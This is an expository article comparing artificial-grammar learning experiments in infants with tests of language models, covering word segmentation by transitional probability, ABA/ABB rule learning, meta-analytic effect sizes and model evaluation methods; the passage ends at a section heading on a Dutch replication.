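# Artificial-grammar learning in infants and in language models

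## What an artificial grammar is, and how infants and language models are tested on one

An artificial grammar is a small set of invented rules that generates strings of nonsense syllables, words or symbols for an experiment. Experimenters expose a learner to some of the strings, then test how the learner responds to others. Psychologists began using the method in the 1960s, when Arthur Reber studied adults memorizing rule-generated letter strings and Martin Braine taught nine- and ten-year-olds a language of two-word phrases. In the 1990s they extended it to infants, most famously in a 1996 study in which eight-month-olds listened to an unbroken stream of syllables. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text.

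The comparison bears on an old dispute about how much of a language a learner can pick up from exposure alone and how much the learner must already have. The evidence from infants is less secure than many textbooks suggest. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) looked in 30 laboratories for the best-known result, that seven-month-olds learn patterns such as *ga ti ga*, and did not find it.

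### Why experimenters invent languages

Nobody has a full record of what a particular child has heard. A child who uses a construction correctly may have learned a general rule or may be repeating a remembered chunk, and recordings of ordinary speech are seldom enough to determine which. Culbertson and Schuler (2019), in *Artificial Language Learning in Children*, add that comparing children across languages helps little, because two languages that differ in the feature of interest also differ in many other ways. Linguists would also like to know whether some patterns are missing from all known languages because people find them hard to learn, which they cannot find out by watching children learn real languages.

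An experimenter who invents a language can choose every string the learner meets, build two languages that differ in a single rule, and include rules that no human language has. The experimenter can also control the sound. Visser and colleagues adjusted their recorded syllables to nearly the same length, loudness and pitch, so that infants could not tell the patterns apart by intonation.

Inventing a language rules out earlier exposure only to its particular strings and rules, and only if the experimenter has not copied them from a published study. Infants have heard months of speech before they come to the laboratory, and a nonsense syllable can sound like a real word. One classic set of syllables included two that sound like the English words "die" and "why". If a language model was trained on a large share of the public internet, its training data almost certainly included *ga* and *ti*,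 along with many repeating patterns, and perhaps descriptions of the experiments themselves.

*Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026) distinguishes two ways to make such a language. The experimenter can write a grammar and generate strings from it, or alter real text by rule, for instance by reversing part of each sentence. Altered text keeps the richness of real language, but it also keeps the source language's peculiarities and may contain errors introduced by the alteration. Generated text gives the experimenter more control but may be unrealistically simple. The infant experiments use small generated languages, while work on models uses both kinds.

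### Exposure, then new strings

A toy language might have three A-words (*lum*, *fep*, *bon*), three B-words (*dak*, *sil*, *tiv*) and the rule Braine used, that an A-word comes first and a B-word second. The rule allows nine strings. The experimenter repeatedly plays six of them, chosen so that every word occurs equally often, and holds back *lum tiv*, *fep dak* and *bon sil*. The learner is then tested on these three and their reversals, *tiv lum*, *dak fep* and *sil bon*. All six test strings are new and the two sets contain the same words, so a learner that has only memorized whole strings has no basis for treating the sets differently. A learner that does treat them differently has generalized, which means it has applied something it learned from the training strings to strings it had not heard before.

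Passing this test does not show exactly what the learner picked up, since one that had only noted which words come first would also pass. Much of the argument over artificial grammars concerns simple explanations of this sort, and experimenters address them by changing what they leave out of training. They can, for example, use entirely new words at test. This works for *ga ti ga*, where the third syllable repeats the first whatever the syllables are, but not for the toy language, where nothing marks a new word as an A or a B.

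As a further precaution, experimenters have half the learners hear strings from one grammar and half from another, then give everyone the same test strings. A string that follows the rule for one group breaks it for the other. If infants just like the sound of certain strings, that preference cancels out when the experimenters combine the two groups' results.

Experimenters sometimes deliberately use exposure strings that fit two or more rules equally well. They then test the learner on strings for which the rules give different results, so there is no wrong answer. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes this as a standard way to study inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one generalization over others that fit the same examples.

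Infants in these experiments get no feedback on whether they are right. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, argue that early language acquisition must also happen largely without feedback, since parents rarely correct a child's grammar. Statistical learning is one kind of learning from exposure alone, in which the learner picks up regularities in how often elements occur together.

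### Measuring what an infant has learned

Infants can't follow an instruction to sort new strings into right and wrong, as adults can, so laboratories measure looking time, which is how long an infant keeps looking while a test string plays. The infant usually sits on the lap of a caregiver, who wears headphones playing other sounds to avoid influencing the result. In the procedure used by Visser and colleagues, the exposure phase, which infant researchers call familiarization, lasts just under two minutes and continues whether or not the infant is watching. Twelve test trials follow. Before each trial, an eye-catching display draws the infant's gaze to a fixed point. A test string then repeats until the infant has looked away for more than two seconds or 15 seconds have passed.

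Laboratories differ in what the infant looks at and who does the timing:

- In the headturn preference procedure a light or screen comes on to the infant's left or right. The sound starts when the infant turns toward it, and an observer times how long the turn lasts.
- In central fixation there is one screen straight ahead, showing something uninformative such as a checkerboard, and an observer times the looking.
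- Eye tracking uses the same single screen, with a device that follows the eyes in place of the observer.

The choice of method can affect the result. In *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference* (2020), the ManyBabies Consortium had 67 laboratories measure how much infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults use with babies. The preference was strongest when measured with headturns. Headturns may be a more sensitive measure because turning the head is a more active response than moving the eyes, or the laboratories that used them may have been better at testing this particular preference.

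If infants look reliably longer at either rule-following or rule-breaking strings, they can tell the two apart. Longer looking at the rule-breaking strings is called a novelty preference, and longer looking at the rule-following ones a familiarity preference. The usual explanation is a model by Hunter and Ames, in which infants attend to a repeated stimulus until they have taken it in, then turn to something new. The model predicts that infants switch after longer exposure, and switch sooner when they are older or the task is easier, according to *ManyBabies 5*, the ManyBabies 5 Team's plan for a large test of these predictions. Some evidence supports counting both preferences as learning. In *Making Sense of Infant Familiarity and Novelty Responses to Words*, DePaolis, Keren-Portnoy and Vihman (2016) played familiar and unfamiliar words to 59 ten-month-olds, and the infants who showed either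 preference were more advanced in phonetic development than those who showed neither.

This flexibility makes a hypothesis hard to refute, because a preference in either direction would confirm it. *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality* predicted that infants would show a preference but not which one, partly because results had varied in earlier rule-learning studies. Null results are also hard to interpret. If the Hunter and Ames model is right, an infant who has learned the pattern will at some point, while switching between preferences, look equally long at both kinds of string, and a group in which some infants prefer the new strings and others the familiar ones can average out to no preference. Visser and colleagues avoided part of the problem by predicting a novelty preference before they collected data.

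It is also unclear what a long look means. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, write that an infant may look longer out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely distinguish between these. They also warn that an infant's score on one occasion may poorly predict that infant's score on another, so the conclusions apply to groups of infants.

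Looking times vary so much that a difference of one second means little until one knows the spread. An effect size expresses the difference in units of that spread. The one most common in this literature is Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (mean looking time for rule-breaking strings − mean for rule-following strings) / standard deviation

The factor *J* corrects for small samples and is about 0.95 for 16 infants. Suppose infants look for 8.0 seconds on average at rule-breaking strings and 6.5 at rule-following ones, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. The raw ratio is 0.5, and *g* is about 0.47. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means a familiarity preference, because the rule-following time is subtracted from the rule-breaking time. If the standard deviation is that of the infants' difference scores, and those scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that about 69 infants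 in 100 look longer at the rule-breaking strings. An effect of 0.2 means that about 58 do. Researchers do not all divide by the same standard deviation, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

Effect size also determines how many infants a laboratory needs to test. The ManyBabies Consortium planned for an effect of 0.72, which a laboratory could detect four times out of five with 17 infants. It measured an effect of 0.35, about half the average in the earlier literature. (Its measure was Cohen's *d*, which is *g* without the small-sample correction.) Detecting an effect of 0.35 equally often takes about 66 infants, and a laboratory that tests 16 will miss it more often than not.

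### Two ways a language model can learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, which start out random. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The text doesn't need to be labeled, because it already contains the next token. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller, chosen set of material.

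In-context learning is when a trained model picks up a pattern from its prompt, the text it is given to continue, with no change to its weights. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, give the example of a prompt that pairs strawberry with red and banana with yellow, and then offers plum. Large models can often supply the missing colour. The pattern exists only in the network's activity while it processes that prompt, so a new prompt starts without it. Learning in the weights happens during training or fine-tuning and lasts from one prompt to the next. In-context learning does not require worked examples, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) counts picking up a new language from a prompt as a case of it.

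*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) argues that it is unsurprising that a network trained only to predict text learns from its prompt. At every position in a text, the network predicts the next token and then receives the correct token as input. Texts are full of local regularities, such as a character's name or the layout of a list, and a network makes fewer errors if it uses the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Pretraining therefore favours weights that let the network learn within a text.

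Learning in weights and learning in context can lead to different behaviour on the same material. Russin and colleagues found that networks learning only in their weights did better with shuffled examples than with examples grouped by category, because training on one group overwrote what the network had learned from the one before. Networks with suitable earlier training, learning in context, did better with grouped examples when a simple rule governed the task. A claim that a model "learned" a grammar is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of learning. Aslin and Saffran remark that infants learn from every encounter much as large language models do. That comparison fits a model in training, but a finished model's weights normally stay the same however many prompts it processes.

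### Testing a model

The simplest test is completion. The experimenter puts grammatical strings in the prompt, adds the start of a new one, and checks whether the model's continuation obeys the rule. After several strings like *ga ti ga*, the model should continue *wo fe* with *wo*. This is easy to score when the rule permits only one continuation. In the toy language above, though, any of three words could follow *lum*, and a correct choice might reflect only how common that word was in the prompt.

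A finer measure uses the probabilities directly. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and researchers usually add up logarithms instead:

log P(string) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

They then compare the totals for a minimal pair, two strings that differ in one respect, where one obeys the grammar and the other breaks it. They use pairs because a string's probability depends on more than whether it is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as determined jointly by how likely someone is to express its message and whether the message is worded correctly. A grammatical sentence can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unlikely. GPT-2,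 an early OpenAI model, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people write mostly about one moon.

Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so if a model knew the grammar, a single probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues argue that no such cut-off need exist, because differences in the messages that sentences convey can affect probability more than grammar does. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this. Probability did poorly at separating unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but within pairs, differences in probability correlated with differences in human judgments.

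Nonsense strings carry no message, which removes that complication, but others remain. For example, pretraining may have given a model a bias toward repeated tokens, whatever the prompt contains. Researchers can control for this as they do with infants, by giving the model strings from grammar 1 in one prompt and from grammar 2 in another, then checking whether its preference between the same two test strings, *x* and *y*, shifts.

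Shift = [log P(*x*) − log P(*y*)] after grammar 1 − [log P(*x*) − log P(*y*)] after grammar 2

If *x* follows grammar 1 and *y* follows grammar 2, learning should make the shift positive. A constant preference for *x* appears in both brackets, so it cancels.

The experimenter can also ask the model whether a string is grammatical. Hu and colleagues consider this a poor measure because a correct answer requires more than knowledge of grammar. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could know as much about sentence structure as another model and still fail. Infants can't be asked the question at all. Minimal pairs are the available measure closest to looking time, since both compare responses to two kinds of string and neither requires the learner to understand an instruction. However, a higher probability always counts in favour of a string, whereas a longer look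 can count for or against it.

### What researchers compare with what

Researchers set infants beside models in three ways, and they disagree about which suits which question.

An infant's session can be reproduced for a language model by putting the familiarization strings in a prompt, followed by the test strings. The amount of exposure can match exactly. For example, Visser and colleagues played 16 strings three times each, which fits in a few lines of text. The learners' histories do not match at all, because the model has been through pretraining and the infant has had a few months of life. It is also uncertain whether the infant's learning is as temporary as the model's learning from a prompt. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likens changes in a model's weights to the consolidation of human memories. On that analogy, a prompt would correspond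 to what an infant holds in mind before any consolidation.

An infant's session can be compared to a short training run, in which the strings serve as training data and the network's weights change. If the network starts from random weights, the experimenter knows everything it has been trained on, whereas no one knows everything an infant has experienced. But such networks learn slowly. Those that Russin and colleagues trained from scratch could not make use of a few examples until many small weight adjustments had accumulated, so a researcher may have to repeat the strings far more often than any infant hears them. Starting from a pretrained model eases this problem but brings back the difference between the model's earlier training and the infant's earlier experience.

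Researchers can also compare a model's entire training with a child's years of language experience, asking what the model knows at the end and how much text it needed. They can generate all the training text from an artificial grammar or use an artificial rule to alter a real corpus. The standard complaint is that models need too much training, which *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) puts at many orders of magnitude more than infants get. Some researchers therefore train small models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears, including transcripts of child-directed speech (adults talking to young children).

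## Finding words in a stream of syllables

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant who doesn't yet know any words has to work out where each one begins and ends. Stress and other features of pronunciation can mark the boundaries, but they do so differently across languages, so the infant would first have to learn which features matter in the language it hears. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested a cue that is in principle available in any language, which is how regularly one syllable follows another. In *pretty baby*, *ty* often follows *pre* because together they make a word, while *ba* is only one of many syllables that can follow *ty*.

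### Transitional probability

The transitional probability (TP) from one syllable to another is the probability that the second comes next, given that the first has just occurred:

TP(X → Y) = number of times Y directly follows X / number of times X occurs

Four of the invented words in the 1996 study were *tupiro*, *golabu*, *bidaku* and *padoti*. Three copies of each, run together, might give this stream:

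*tupirogolabutupirobidakutupiropadotigolabubidakugolabupadotibidakupadoti*

The syllable *tu* occurs three times, and *pi* follows it every time. The syllable *ro* also occurs three times, but *go*, *bi* and *pa* each follow it once.

| Transition | Position | Y follows X | X occurs | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tu → pi | inside *tupiro* | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| pi → ro | inside *tupiro* | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
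| ro → go | between *tupiro* and *golabu* | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| go → la | inside *golabu* | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The other words behave the same way, so a listener who starts a new word wherever the probability dips will recover all four. Real speech is much less regular. For example, many English words have only one syllable and so contain no internal transitions.

### The 1996 experiments

In the first experiment, 24 eight-month-olds from English-speaking American homes heard two minutes of such a stream. It contained each word 45 times, in random order but never twice in a row. A speech synthesizer produced the syllables in a monotone at 270 a minute, with no pauses or stress, so transitional probabilities were the only cue to word boundaries. The infants then had 12 test trials in the headturn procedure.

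Two of the test strings were words from the stream, such as *tupiro*. The other two were nonwords, such as *dapiku*, which used syllables from the stream in combinations that never occurred in it. Half of the infants heard a second language, for which the words and nonwords were swapped. Infants looked for an average of 8.85 seconds during nonwords and 7.97 seconds during words, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.04).

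An infant could pass that test by noticing that two syllables had never occurred together. The second experiment, with 24 other infants, ruled this out by replacing the nonwords with part-words, each made of the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. For example, infants heard the part-word *pigola* whenever *golatu* followed *daropi*. Part-words differed from words only in their first transition, which had a probability of 0.33 instead of 1. Infants looked for 7.60 seconds during part-words and 6.77 seconds during words (p < 0.03).

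Most theories of the time gave innate structure the main role in language acquisition. Saffran, Aslin and Newport argued that this was premature because infants could extract this much in two minutes. They left open whether the ability was specific to language. In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Bates and Elman wrote that the study had "proven that babies can learn".

### Counting or calculating

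Word frequency was a confound in the second experiment. Infants heard each word 45 times but each part-word only about 15 times, because any of three other words could follow a given word. They could have told words from part-words by frequency alone, without any sensitivity to transitional probability.

Aslin, Saffran and Newport removed the difference in frequency between words and part-words in a 1998 follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*. They made two of the four words twice as common as the others, so that a part-word spanning the two common words occurred as often as one of the rarer words. Infants still distinguished the part-words from the rarer words, which differed in how well each syllable predicted the next.

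In a similar 2009 study, Bruna Pelucchi and colleagues played natural Italian sentences to American eight-month-olds. Each target word, such as *bici* or *fuga*, occurred six times. For some targets, the sentences also contained 12 other words with the same first syllable, so that *bi* occurred 18 times and the probability of *ci* after it fell from 1 to 0.33. Infants listened longer to the targets whose syllables had occurred only together. This is a familiarity preference, the reverse of what the 1996 infants showed. A second study added more occurrences of the final syllables instead and had the same outcome.

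These controls rule out a simple count of whole words, but they don't establish that infants calculate a ratio. Swingley and Algayres (2024), in *Computational Modeling of the Segmentation of Sentence Stimuli From an Infant Word-Finding Study*, describe an alternative in which infants remember any sequence they hear often, and the memory of *bici* weakens whenever *bi* occurs without *ci*. Such an infant would also prefer words with high transitional probabilities.

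### How large the effect is

*Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation* (Black and Bergmann, 2017) collected 68 effects from 20 papers, covering 1,454 infants between 4.5 and 11 months old. Seventeen came from conceptual replications, which kept close to the original procedure and added no other cue to word boundaries. Many of the other studies tested the limits of the ability, for instance by stressing syllables in a way that suggested different boundaries. The table gives the average Hedges' *g*, where a positive value means longer looking at nonwords or part-words. The two original experiments had values of 0.40 and 0.38.

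| Studies | All speech | Synthesized speech | Natural speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual replications | 0.21 (17 effects) | 0.32 (11) | 0.02 (6) |
| All studies | 0.09 (68 effects) | 0.23 (38) | −0.05 (30) |

The average for the replications is about half the original effect and only just distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.02 to 0.40). The average for all studies is not distinguishable from zero (−0.02 to 0.19). The effect depended on the voice. Synthesized speech produced a reliable novelty preference in both sets of studies, and recordings of human speakers produced no reliable preference in either. Black and Bergmann found no effect of the infants' age, or of whether other cues agreed with the transitional probabilities.

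They doubt that infants can do this only with artificial voices. Natural speech is more complex, so infants may take longer to get used to it and may still prefer what is familiar when the test begins. An earlier meta-analysis of word-finding in natural speech, by Bergmann and Cristia, found a familiarity preference of about 0.22. A mix of familiarity and novelty preferences would pull the average toward zero. But if this explanation were right, infants should also shift toward novelty as they get older, and the data show no such shift. An average near zero could equally come from infants who learned nothing.

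Most of the individual studies were too small to detect the effect reliably. A study with the median sample of 22 infants would detect an effect of 0.21 about one time in six, and it would need 180 infants to detect it four times out of five. Black and Bergmann found no clear statistical sign of publication bias, but because the effect is so small, they expect that some failed replications were never published.

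### Whether learners store the words

An infant who tracks the probabilities may still not have learned any words. Expecting *pi* after *tu* is different from remembering *tupiro* as an item with a beginning and an end, ready to be given a meaning. Endress and de Seyssel (2025), in *The specificity of sequential statistical learning*, argue that tracking probabilities does not lead to memories of this kind. They played continuous streams to adults and then asked them to recall what they had heard. Eighty-two percent did not produce a single high-probability item. Among the 30% who produced either a high-probability or a low-probability item, half produced high-probability items and half low-probability ones. Yet participants favoured the high-probability items in a recognition test, where they only had to choose between items. Participants formed memories of the items themselves only when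 they had heard the words one at a time.

Endress and de Seyssel explain this with Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between units that are active together. If the unit for *tu* is still active when *pi* arrives, the link between them strengthens, and with repetition the links come to reflect the transitional probabilities. Such a network stores no list of words, but it can reproduce a result that others had taken as evidence of stored words, that people recognize whole units from a stream better than parts of those units. In earlier experiments, people also found high-probability items familiar when their syllables were in the reverse of their order in the stream, although they could not have heard those items before.

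Other researchers, including Graf Estes and colleagues and Isbilen and colleagues, think learners do store what they segment. The infant experiments can't show whether this is right, because looking time measures something closer to recognition than to recall, and eight-month-olds can't list the words they heard. Endress and de Seyssel's recall results come from adults, and they apply to infants only if infants and adults learn from the stream in the same way.

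In their 2025 review, Aslin and Saffran take the opposing position, though they do not discuss the recall results. They describe the 1996 study as one of learning and memory for specific words, and their account of later development depends on infants remembering those words. In this account, an infant starts by tracking sequences of syllables. Once it has learned some words, it can track regularities in sequences of words, and each word it finds changes how it represents the speech that follows.

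That later stage could still happen on Endress and de Seyssel's view, if the stored words came from somewhere else. They point out that natural speech arrives in short phrases, marked by rhythm and intonation, which even newborns perceive. An infant who hears *thebaby* as one phrase already knows where it starts and ends, and only needs to choose between *the baby* and *theba by*. Transitional probabilities might help with that choice, but pauses and phrase edges would already mark many of the word boundaries.

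### Prediction error in models trained on phonemes

A language model trained on speech sounds has no word list either, so researchers can use it to test how far prediction alone goes toward finding words. Jeffrey Elman, co-author of the *Science* commentary, had tried this in 1990 with a small network that predicted the next letter in text without spaces. Its errors rose at the start of each new word, as one would expect from transitional probabilities. If prediction error is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to whatever comes next, a perfect predictor of the *tupiro* stream has an error of 0 bits inside words and about 1.6 bits at each boundary. A modern language model bases its predictions on a long stretch of earlier material rather than on one syllable, as a transitional probability does.

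Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, trained small models with the same design as GPT-2 on child-directed speech in 31 languages. They converted transcripts into phonemes, the individual speech sounds of a language, and deleted the boundaries between words while keeping those between utterances. *What do you see* became one run of phonemes with a marker at the end. After training, they took four measures at each position:

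- the prediction error for the phoneme that actually came next;
- the rank of that phoneme in the model's list of possibilities, from most to least likely;
- the entropy of the model's prediction, meaning how widely it spread its probability over the possibilities;
- the probability that the utterance would end there.

Each of these measures tends to rise where a new word begins. Goriely and Buttery placed a boundary at every local peak, wherever a measure passed a threshold, or wherever it jumped by more than a set amount from the previous position. The peak rule missed the boundary before *help* in *can I help you* because *I* is a single phoneme and two peaks can't be next to each other. The other two rules avoid this problem, but each needs a cut-off fitted to data, so they are not fully unsupervised.

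They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of placed boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found, on a scale from 0 to 100. The trained models did significantly better than untrained ones in all 31 languages. But the raw scores are hard to interpret, because an untrained model, whose boundaries are essentially random, scored 20 in Quechua and 55 in Cantonese. Words in the transcripts average 6.2 phonemes in Quechua and 2.4 in Cantonese, so a random guess hits a boundary far more often in Cantonese. Differences in score between languages may therefore reflect word length more than learning.

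Goriely and Buttery also trained a simple classifier to detect word endings from the models' internal activity. It too beat the untrained baseline in every language, though the baseline again varied, from 51% in French to 68% in Italian, where four vowels end 84% of words. The models had picked up information about word boundaries from training data that didn't mark them.

For 38 of the 60 models, the best guide to word boundaries was the probability that the utterance would end, rather than prediction error. Every utterance ends at the end of a word, so a model that learns which sounds typically end an utterance also learns something about how words end. The infants in the 1996 study heard a stream with no utterance endings to learn from. In this respect, the models' success fits Endress and de Seyssel's emphasis on edges at least as well as it fits the idea that dips in probability mark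 word boundaries.

The models also needed far more material. Their performance improved when the training text grew from about 20,000 words to about 180,000, and changed little beyond that. The infants heard 180 words, a thousandth as many. Counting repetition widens the gap, because Goriely and Buttery's smallest models had already gone through the 20,000 words about 800 times when their first version was saved.

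But those models started from random weights and had to learn the sound patterns of a whole language, while the infants had already heard eight months of speech and had to find only four new words. Goriely and Buttery do not claim to simulate a child. They note that infants may not yet have phoneme categories at this age, and that converting transcripts to phonemes removes accents and other variation. Daniel Swingley found that even adult native speakers could identify only about half of the word-initial consonants in infant-directed speech with better than 50% accuracy.

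### Speech models on the infants' task

A closer match to the infant experiment would be to train a model on a large amount of sound, then play it the artificial stream with its weights fixed. Orhan, Al Roumi and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of in-context structure detection through self-supervised learning*, ran such a test with wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from unlabeled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of sound. They trained versions of it on speech, music and environmental noise, then played them a stream of three-syllable words modeled on the 1996 study, with random syllables before and after. During the word stream, the model's prediction error fell progressively on the second and third syllables of the words, which is an instance of in-context learning.

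The effect also grew with more pretraining. Orhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary learning from natural sounds can produce the ability to find such patterns without a built-in mechanism for it. An infant's quick learning in the laboratory could likewise depend on the preceding months of listening, though results from a model can only show that this is possible. Unlike the infant study, the experiment did not compare words with part-words after the stream, and prediction error would also fall in a learner that tracks probabilities without storing words. *Statistical Learning in Speech* (2021) reported a similar result with the syllable streams from the 1996 and 1998 studies. Its network, designed to resemble the brain's circuits, predicted the next tenth of a second of its own activity in line with the transitional probabilities.

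Swingley and Algayres used the recordings from the Italian experiments. Their system builds on a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on 1,000 hours of read English, which they consider a reasonable approximation of what a North American eight-month-old has heard. It allows a boundary every 40 milliseconds and estimates how common each candidate stretch of sound is by counting similar stretches elsewhere. It then divides each sentence into the most probable sequence of stretches, updates its estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop improving.

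In 100 runs on each of four sets of sentences, the system extracted the exact high-probability words more often than the exact low-probability ones in all four sets, in line with the infants' preference. It never calculates a transitional probability. It favours common stretches of sound, and it often extracted as separate units the syllables that Pelucchi and colleagues had added elsewhere, which broke up the low-probability words. This makes the memory-and-dilution explanation more plausible for infants too. The system was still poor at finding words, and in most sentences it did not extract the exact target in any run. It is unknown whether infants miss as many, because the experiments measured their preferences only after all the sentences had finished.

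Models of this kind contain more information about words than such a low success rate suggests. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) trained a classifier to identify words from brief slices of the internal activity of wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT. With activity from the best layers, it was right more than 90% of the time, and it still did well after they removed most of the information about individual phonemes. The classifier was trained on correct word labels, but when Huo and Dunbar applied a method that finds words in HuBERT's activity without labels, its F1 score for locating both edges of a word was only about 17 out of 100.

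## ABA and ABB patterns in infants

Transitional probabilities describe only syllables that an infant has already heard, but much of grammar also applies to new words. Someone who learns that *the three daxes* is a plural noun phrase can immediately say *the three daxes are asleep*. In 1999 Gary Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-olds could learn a simple rule of this kind from about two minutes of speech. The study used identity rules, which specify only which positions hold the same item, as in ABA (*ga ti ga*) and ABB (*ga ti ti*).

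The 2026 study by Visser and colleagues has done the most to undermine the finding. They count over 1,000 citations of the finding and name seven language acquisition textbooks that mention it.

### The original experiments

Marcus and colleagues ran three experiments, each testing 16 infants with the headturn procedure. In the first, some infants heard 16 ABA strings three times each, and the others heard 16 ABB strings. At test, all the infants heard both ABA strings (*wo fe wo* and *de ko de*) and ABB strings (*wo fe fe* and *de ko ko*) made from new syllables. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when a string broke the pattern they had heard before the test.

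The syllables in the first experiment allowed another explanation. The vocal cords vibrate during voiced consonants such as *g*, *d* and *w*, but not during unvoiced ones such as *t*, *k* and *f*. The consonants in *wo fe wo* are voiced, unvoiced and voiced, as were those in *ga ti ga* and two other familiarization strings, so infants might have learned this sequence of consonant types. In the second experiment, every familiarization syllable began with a voiced consonant (*le di le*, *wi je wi*), so infants could not have learned from these strings how voiced and unvoiced consonants should be arranged in the test strings (*ba po ba*, *ko ga ko*). Again, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the rule-breaking strings.

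An infant could have passed both tests by noticing whether any syllable came twice in a row, which happens in ABB but not in ABA. The third experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB (*le le di*), which also has a syllable twice in a row. All 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was new to them.

| Experiment | Patterns | Looking at rule-breaking strings | Looking at rule-following strings | Infants who looked longer at rule-breaking strings | Hedges' *g* |
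|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 9.0 s | 6.3 s | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, voicing controlled | 7.35 s | 5.6 s | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 8.5 s | 6.4 s | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

Marcus and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the last control. An infant who attends only to the final two syllables can tell ABB from AAB, because only ABB ends in a repetition. They argued that such an infant could not have succeeded in the 1996 word-finding experiment. They added that noticing a repetition in new syllables is already an achievement, because the infant has to store one syllable and compare the next one with it.

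Marcus and colleagues argued mainly by ruling out other explanations. No infant had heard *wo* followed by *fe*, or *fe* followed by *wo*, during familiarization, so transitional probabilities were equally uninformative about both kinds of test string. Neither kind matched any string the infants could have memorized, and all the strings had three syllables, so counting would not help. The researchers concluded that infants had learned a relation between variables, something like "the third item is the same as the first". On their account, infants have at least two tools for learning language, one that tracks statistics and one that manipulates variables. They added that the simple neural networks popular at the time could not learn such rules, which started a long dispute.

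Even if the infants did everything the table suggests, this conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Endress and colleagues have proposed that people and some other animals have a specialized sensitivity to sameness, strongest when the matching items are next to each other. An infant with that sensitivity could tell ABB from ABA without any general ability to handle variables such as "noun phrase". Visser and colleagues similarly complain that researchers confuse a finding with one interpretation of it when they call the task "rule learning".

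### Extensions, and an average effect

Later experiments gave mixed results on whether infants can learn the patterns without speech. In 2007 Marcus and colleagues reported that infants of about the same age failed to learn them from tones, animal sounds or instrument timbres, although they could recognize a pattern in those sounds after first hearing it in syllables. This suggested that the ability was specialized for speech. But other researchers found that seven-month-olds could learn from pictures of dogs and cats, and from tones if they had first been shown the tones being used to communicate.

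Some patterns also seemed harder than others, though not consistently. Schonberg, Marcus and Johnson tabulated the experiments up to 2018 in *The roles of item repetition and position in infants' abstract rule learning*. Eight-month-olds who had seen sequences of moving shapes in an ABB pattern noticed a change to ABA, but neither eight-month-olds nor 11-month-olds who had seen ABA noticed a change to ABB. With spoken syllables, seven-month-olds had apparently noticed both changes.

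*The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2018) combined 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an average *g* of 0.25 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.40), about a quarter of the average effect in the three original experiments. The average was higher, around 0.4, for speech and for other material that is meaningful to infants, such as faces or pictures of animals. Speech had no reliable further advantage after the analysis accounted for meaningfulness. The paper found no clear change with age and no sign that ABA was harder than patterns with an immediate repetition.

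The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Rabagliati and colleagues measured this variation with a statistic called *Q*, which was 302 for their 95 results, when it should have been about 94 if every experiment had measured the same underlying effect. Some experiments found strong novelty preferences and others found strong familiarity preferences, and differences in age, speech and meaningfulness explained only a little of the variation.

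Rabagliati and colleagues also checked whether publication bias could have created the whole effect. If infants never learned these patterns and journals printed only the experiments that reached significance by luck, the printed *p*-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A real effect would make them bunch near 0. The 36 significant results did bunch near 0, so they concluded that bias alone could not explain the literature. But the test doesn't measure how much bias has inflated the average effect, and a literature in which only some of the experiments had detected something real would also pass it.

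Some failures to replicate the 1999 result went almost unnoticed. In a 2006 footnote, LouAnn Gerken mentioned that a pilot study with seven-month-olds, using the full set of original syllables, had not reproduced it. The infants tended to prefer ABB whichever pattern they had heard first, and Gerken went on to test nine-month-olds instead.

### The Dutch replication

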